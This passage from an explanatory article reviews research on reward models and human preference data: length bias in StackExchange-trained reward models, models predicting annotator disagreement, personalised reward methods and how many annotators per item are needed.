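The evidence for a conflict between the training and test preferences is better. Wang and colleagues used the reward models for best-of-n selection, with 256 answers per prompt from a 7B assistant, and scored the selected answers on two benchmarks that use an AI judge. Arena Hard's judge is instructed to value concise answers, and results there kept improving up to about 10 million training comparisons. AlpacaEval's judge is instructed only to choose the best output from a human perspective, and it tends to favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the 72B reward model did best after 600,000 comparisons. As training continued, the reward models began to pick shorter answers, which suits Arena Hard's judge but not AlpacaEval's.

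These results don't measure how conflicting labels affect a scaling law. The StackExchange voters and the people who labelled the subjective tests were different groups judging different questions, and the voters judged answers written by people instead of chatbots. Nobody knows what share of the votes follows the standard a Chatbot Arena visitor would use, so the experiment has no known primary share α. Even if every StackExchange voter had agreed, the loss would have levelled off on a test that follows a different rule. Net votes also hide disagreement within the forum. In one training example, the preferred answer has 11 upvotes and the other has 8, and the voters may have wanted quite different things.

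On held-out StackExchange votes, which do come from the same population, accuracy kept rising with both data and model size. The forum training also helped elsewhere once the models had some labels of the right kind. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 72B model on three preference datasets, with and without the forum training. The table gives the resulting accuracy on Chatbot Arena with style control.

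| Fine-tuning data | Comparisons | Without forum training | With forum training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The gains are modest and shrink as the fine-tuning set grows. Still, a model can learn something relevant to a subjective test from the extra data even if its loss on that test stays flat.

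### Preferences for longer answers come first

StackExchange voters tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Wang and colleagues used this tendency to compare how quickly a model learns common and less common patterns, splitting the held-out StackExchange pairs by whether the longer or the shorter answer had won. On pairs where the longer answer had won, accuracy was already 82% very early in training and stayed roughly there. On pairs where the shorter answer had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of data.

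A simple calculation shows that the model got better at identifying the winning answer, as well as losing a bias towards length. Suppose the difference between its scores for two answers is the sum of a signal about which answer won, a fixed bonus for the longer answer and a normally distributed error. Accuracies of 82% when the longer answer won and 57% when the shorter one won then correspond to a signal of 0.55 and a bonus of 0.37, in standard deviations of the error. Removing only the bonus would bring both accuracies to 71%. Accuracy didn't fall on pairs where the longer answer won, so the signal must have grown too.

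Wang and colleagues describe the early models as over-relying on length, because the models' predictions correlated with it more strongly than the voters' choices did. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because a model with little information gets the lowest loss by favouring the majority pattern. If voters chose the longer answer 60% of the time and a model had no information except length, its best prediction would be the longer answer every time. Its predictions would then have a correlation of 1 with length, while the votes would have a correlation of only 0.2.

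The "majority" here is a majority of pairs, and the same voter may prefer a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. But if the preference for short answers came mostly from one group of people, a model trained on few comparisons would serve that group worst and more data would mainly benefit them, though average accuracy would not show either effect.

More data could help a model learn the less common pattern, in which the shorter answer is better, because the question and answers usually contain some clue that this is the case. But it could not remove the loss floor that results from pooling the labels of two people who disagree about the same pair.

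### Predicting how people will divide

A developer might instead ask a language model to predict the disagreement. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on five datasets. One has preferences between chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, one has hate-speech labels, and three have emotion labels for online comments. The models had to estimate the share of annotators who would choose a given label.

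Ni and colleagues calculated the correlation between performance and the logarithm of model size for each of 30 combinations of dataset, prompt format and reasoning style. A positive correlation means larger models did better. For the contested items in the last row, between a third and a half of the annotators chose the minority label.

| Task | Combinations in which larger models did better |
|---|---|
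| Predicting the majority label | 26 of 30 |
| Identifying which items people disagree about | 22 of 30 |
| Estimating the split, random items | 21 of 30 |
| Estimating the split, contested items | 17 of 30 |

On the chatbot preferences, larger models were better at identifying disagreement in all six combinations but better at estimating the split on contested items in only one. On the labels for negative emotions, larger models did worse on random items in all six combinations, both at identifying disagreement and at estimating the split. Each correlation is based on only five model sizes, and the models come from different families, so individual values are weak evidence. The overall pattern is more reliable, at least for these models from 2024 and early 2025.

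The models' estimates for contested items were also poor in absolute terms. The true share for these items lies between a third and two-thirds, so a model that always answered 50% would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. On the contested chatbot preferences, the lowest average error for any language model that stated its estimate directly was 18 points.

Ni and colleagues recommend training on human labels, because small models fine-tuned on thousands of labelled items often did better than large ones. On contested chatbot preferences, the two small models' average errors were 9 and 11 points. But on random chatbot items, their predicted disagreement barely correlated with the real disagreement (0.00 and 0.02). The small models had probably learned to answer close to the middle every time. The case for human labels is stronger for hate speech, where the better small model reached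 a correlation of 0.55 and the best large model 0.46.

Models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with a single checkable answer, as in mathematics, estimated how annotators split on contested items better than their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues read a sample of these models' outputs and found that the reasoning mostly relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the annotation guidelines the same way. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their estimates.

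### Datasets that record who chose what

Unlike forum votes and most preference datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment record who made each choice. Researchers at Meta introduced Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). Many annotators contributed several conversations, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of responses.

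Zhang and colleagues collected their dataset because the answers in older ones are too alike to reveal many differences in values. They surveyed 15,000 people and found wide variation within each country, for example between those who preferred secular and those who preferred traditional answers. When they drew four answers to an everyday prompt from a typical language model, only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, so an annotator who preferred those values would usually have no such answer to choose. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Standard training methods learned such preferences poorly from PRISM's original answers but much better from the more varied ones.

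If only sets with a traditional answer provide information about this preference, a dataset with 15% coverage needs four times as many comparisons as one with 60% to provide the same information. Variety then changes the constant in the scaling law. With no coverage, the model would learn nothing about the preference from extra comparisons.

Personal preferences have been hard to detect even when the data identify each annotator. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's reward into a shared part and a personal deviation. On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 comparisons per user, the shared part raised accuracy from an existing reward model's 64% to 67%. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations didn't improve accuracy even for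 users with at least 250 comparisons, nor did they improve it for PRISM users.

The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In one test on artificial users with opposing tastes, a user's own reward function was right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for a shared one. Eldagla and colleagues also added opposing preferences to the PRISM data, and the method recovered them. The researchers acknowledge that real preferences could be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. The method uses the internal representations of a single reward model, which learned to give one score for everybody and may have discarded what distinguishes one person from another.

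Eldagla and colleagues also cast doubt on some earlier results. LoRe, a well-known personalisation method, had reported higher accuracies, but they found that its released code formatted rejected responses as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as plain text, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting this reduced accuracy from about 98% to 59%.

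Other studies do report gains from personalisation. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also builds each user's reward from shared components. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, it predicted preferences 10–15% better than one pooled model. On PRISM, its personalised responses had a win rate about 10% higher. In *P-GenRM* (2026), accuracy on a personalised version of Chatbot Arena rose from 59.8% with one comparison per user to 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and was 72.5% with four.

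A rising curve like this doesn't prove that a model has learned someone's individual taste, because more examples also teach it what people in general prefer. One way to check is to swap in another user's comparisons and see whether accuracy falls. Eldagla and colleagues tested their own method this way, scoring each user's choices with a reward function fitted to someone else. Accuracy fell by about 40 points for the artificial users but hardly changed on PRISM and Community Alignment.

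### How many people, and how many labels from each?

The number of annotators needed per item depends on what the model is supposed to learn. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli trained a small language model on the same items with labels from 3 to 100 randomly chosen annotators per item. The table gives the share of the total improvement, measured from training on the majority label alone to training on all 100 people's answers.

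| Annotators per item | Matching the distribution of answers | Identifying the items people disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

A few annotators are enough to estimate how common the majority answer is, but they often miss the minority. A random sample of three annotators includes nobody from a 10% minority 73% of the time, a sample of ten 35% of the time, and a sample of twenty 12% of the time. Kohli found a similar pattern in safety ratings of chatbot conversations. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), which measures how far annotators split into opposing camps, likewise found little improvement in reliability beyond about 20 annotators per item. Neither study used preferences between responses. If these results also hold for such preferences, the ten annotators on Community Alignment's shared items are enough to estimate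 the usual split but too few to identify reliably which items divide people.

With a limited budget, a developer must also choose between more people and more labels from each person. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, bound the gap between a model's average loss on the collected labels and its average loss over the whole population. With many raters, the bound is proportional to

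√((W/n + B)/m)

where m is the number of raters and n the number of labels from each. W is the variance of the loss across one rater's labels, and B is the variance between raters in their average loss. More labels per rater reduce only the contribution of W. What remains is √(B/m), because a fixed group of raters may not represent everyone else.

With W = 0.09, B = 0.01 and a budget of 10,000 labels, the expression is 0.0104 for 100 raters who give 100 labels each. Unlimited labels from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.0100, but with 10,000 raters who give one label each, it is 0.0032. Barreto and colleagues therefore suggest recruiting as many raters as possible. That is good advice for estimating how well a model serves the population, but it conflicts with learning individual preferences, because a single comparison gives very little information about what one person wants.
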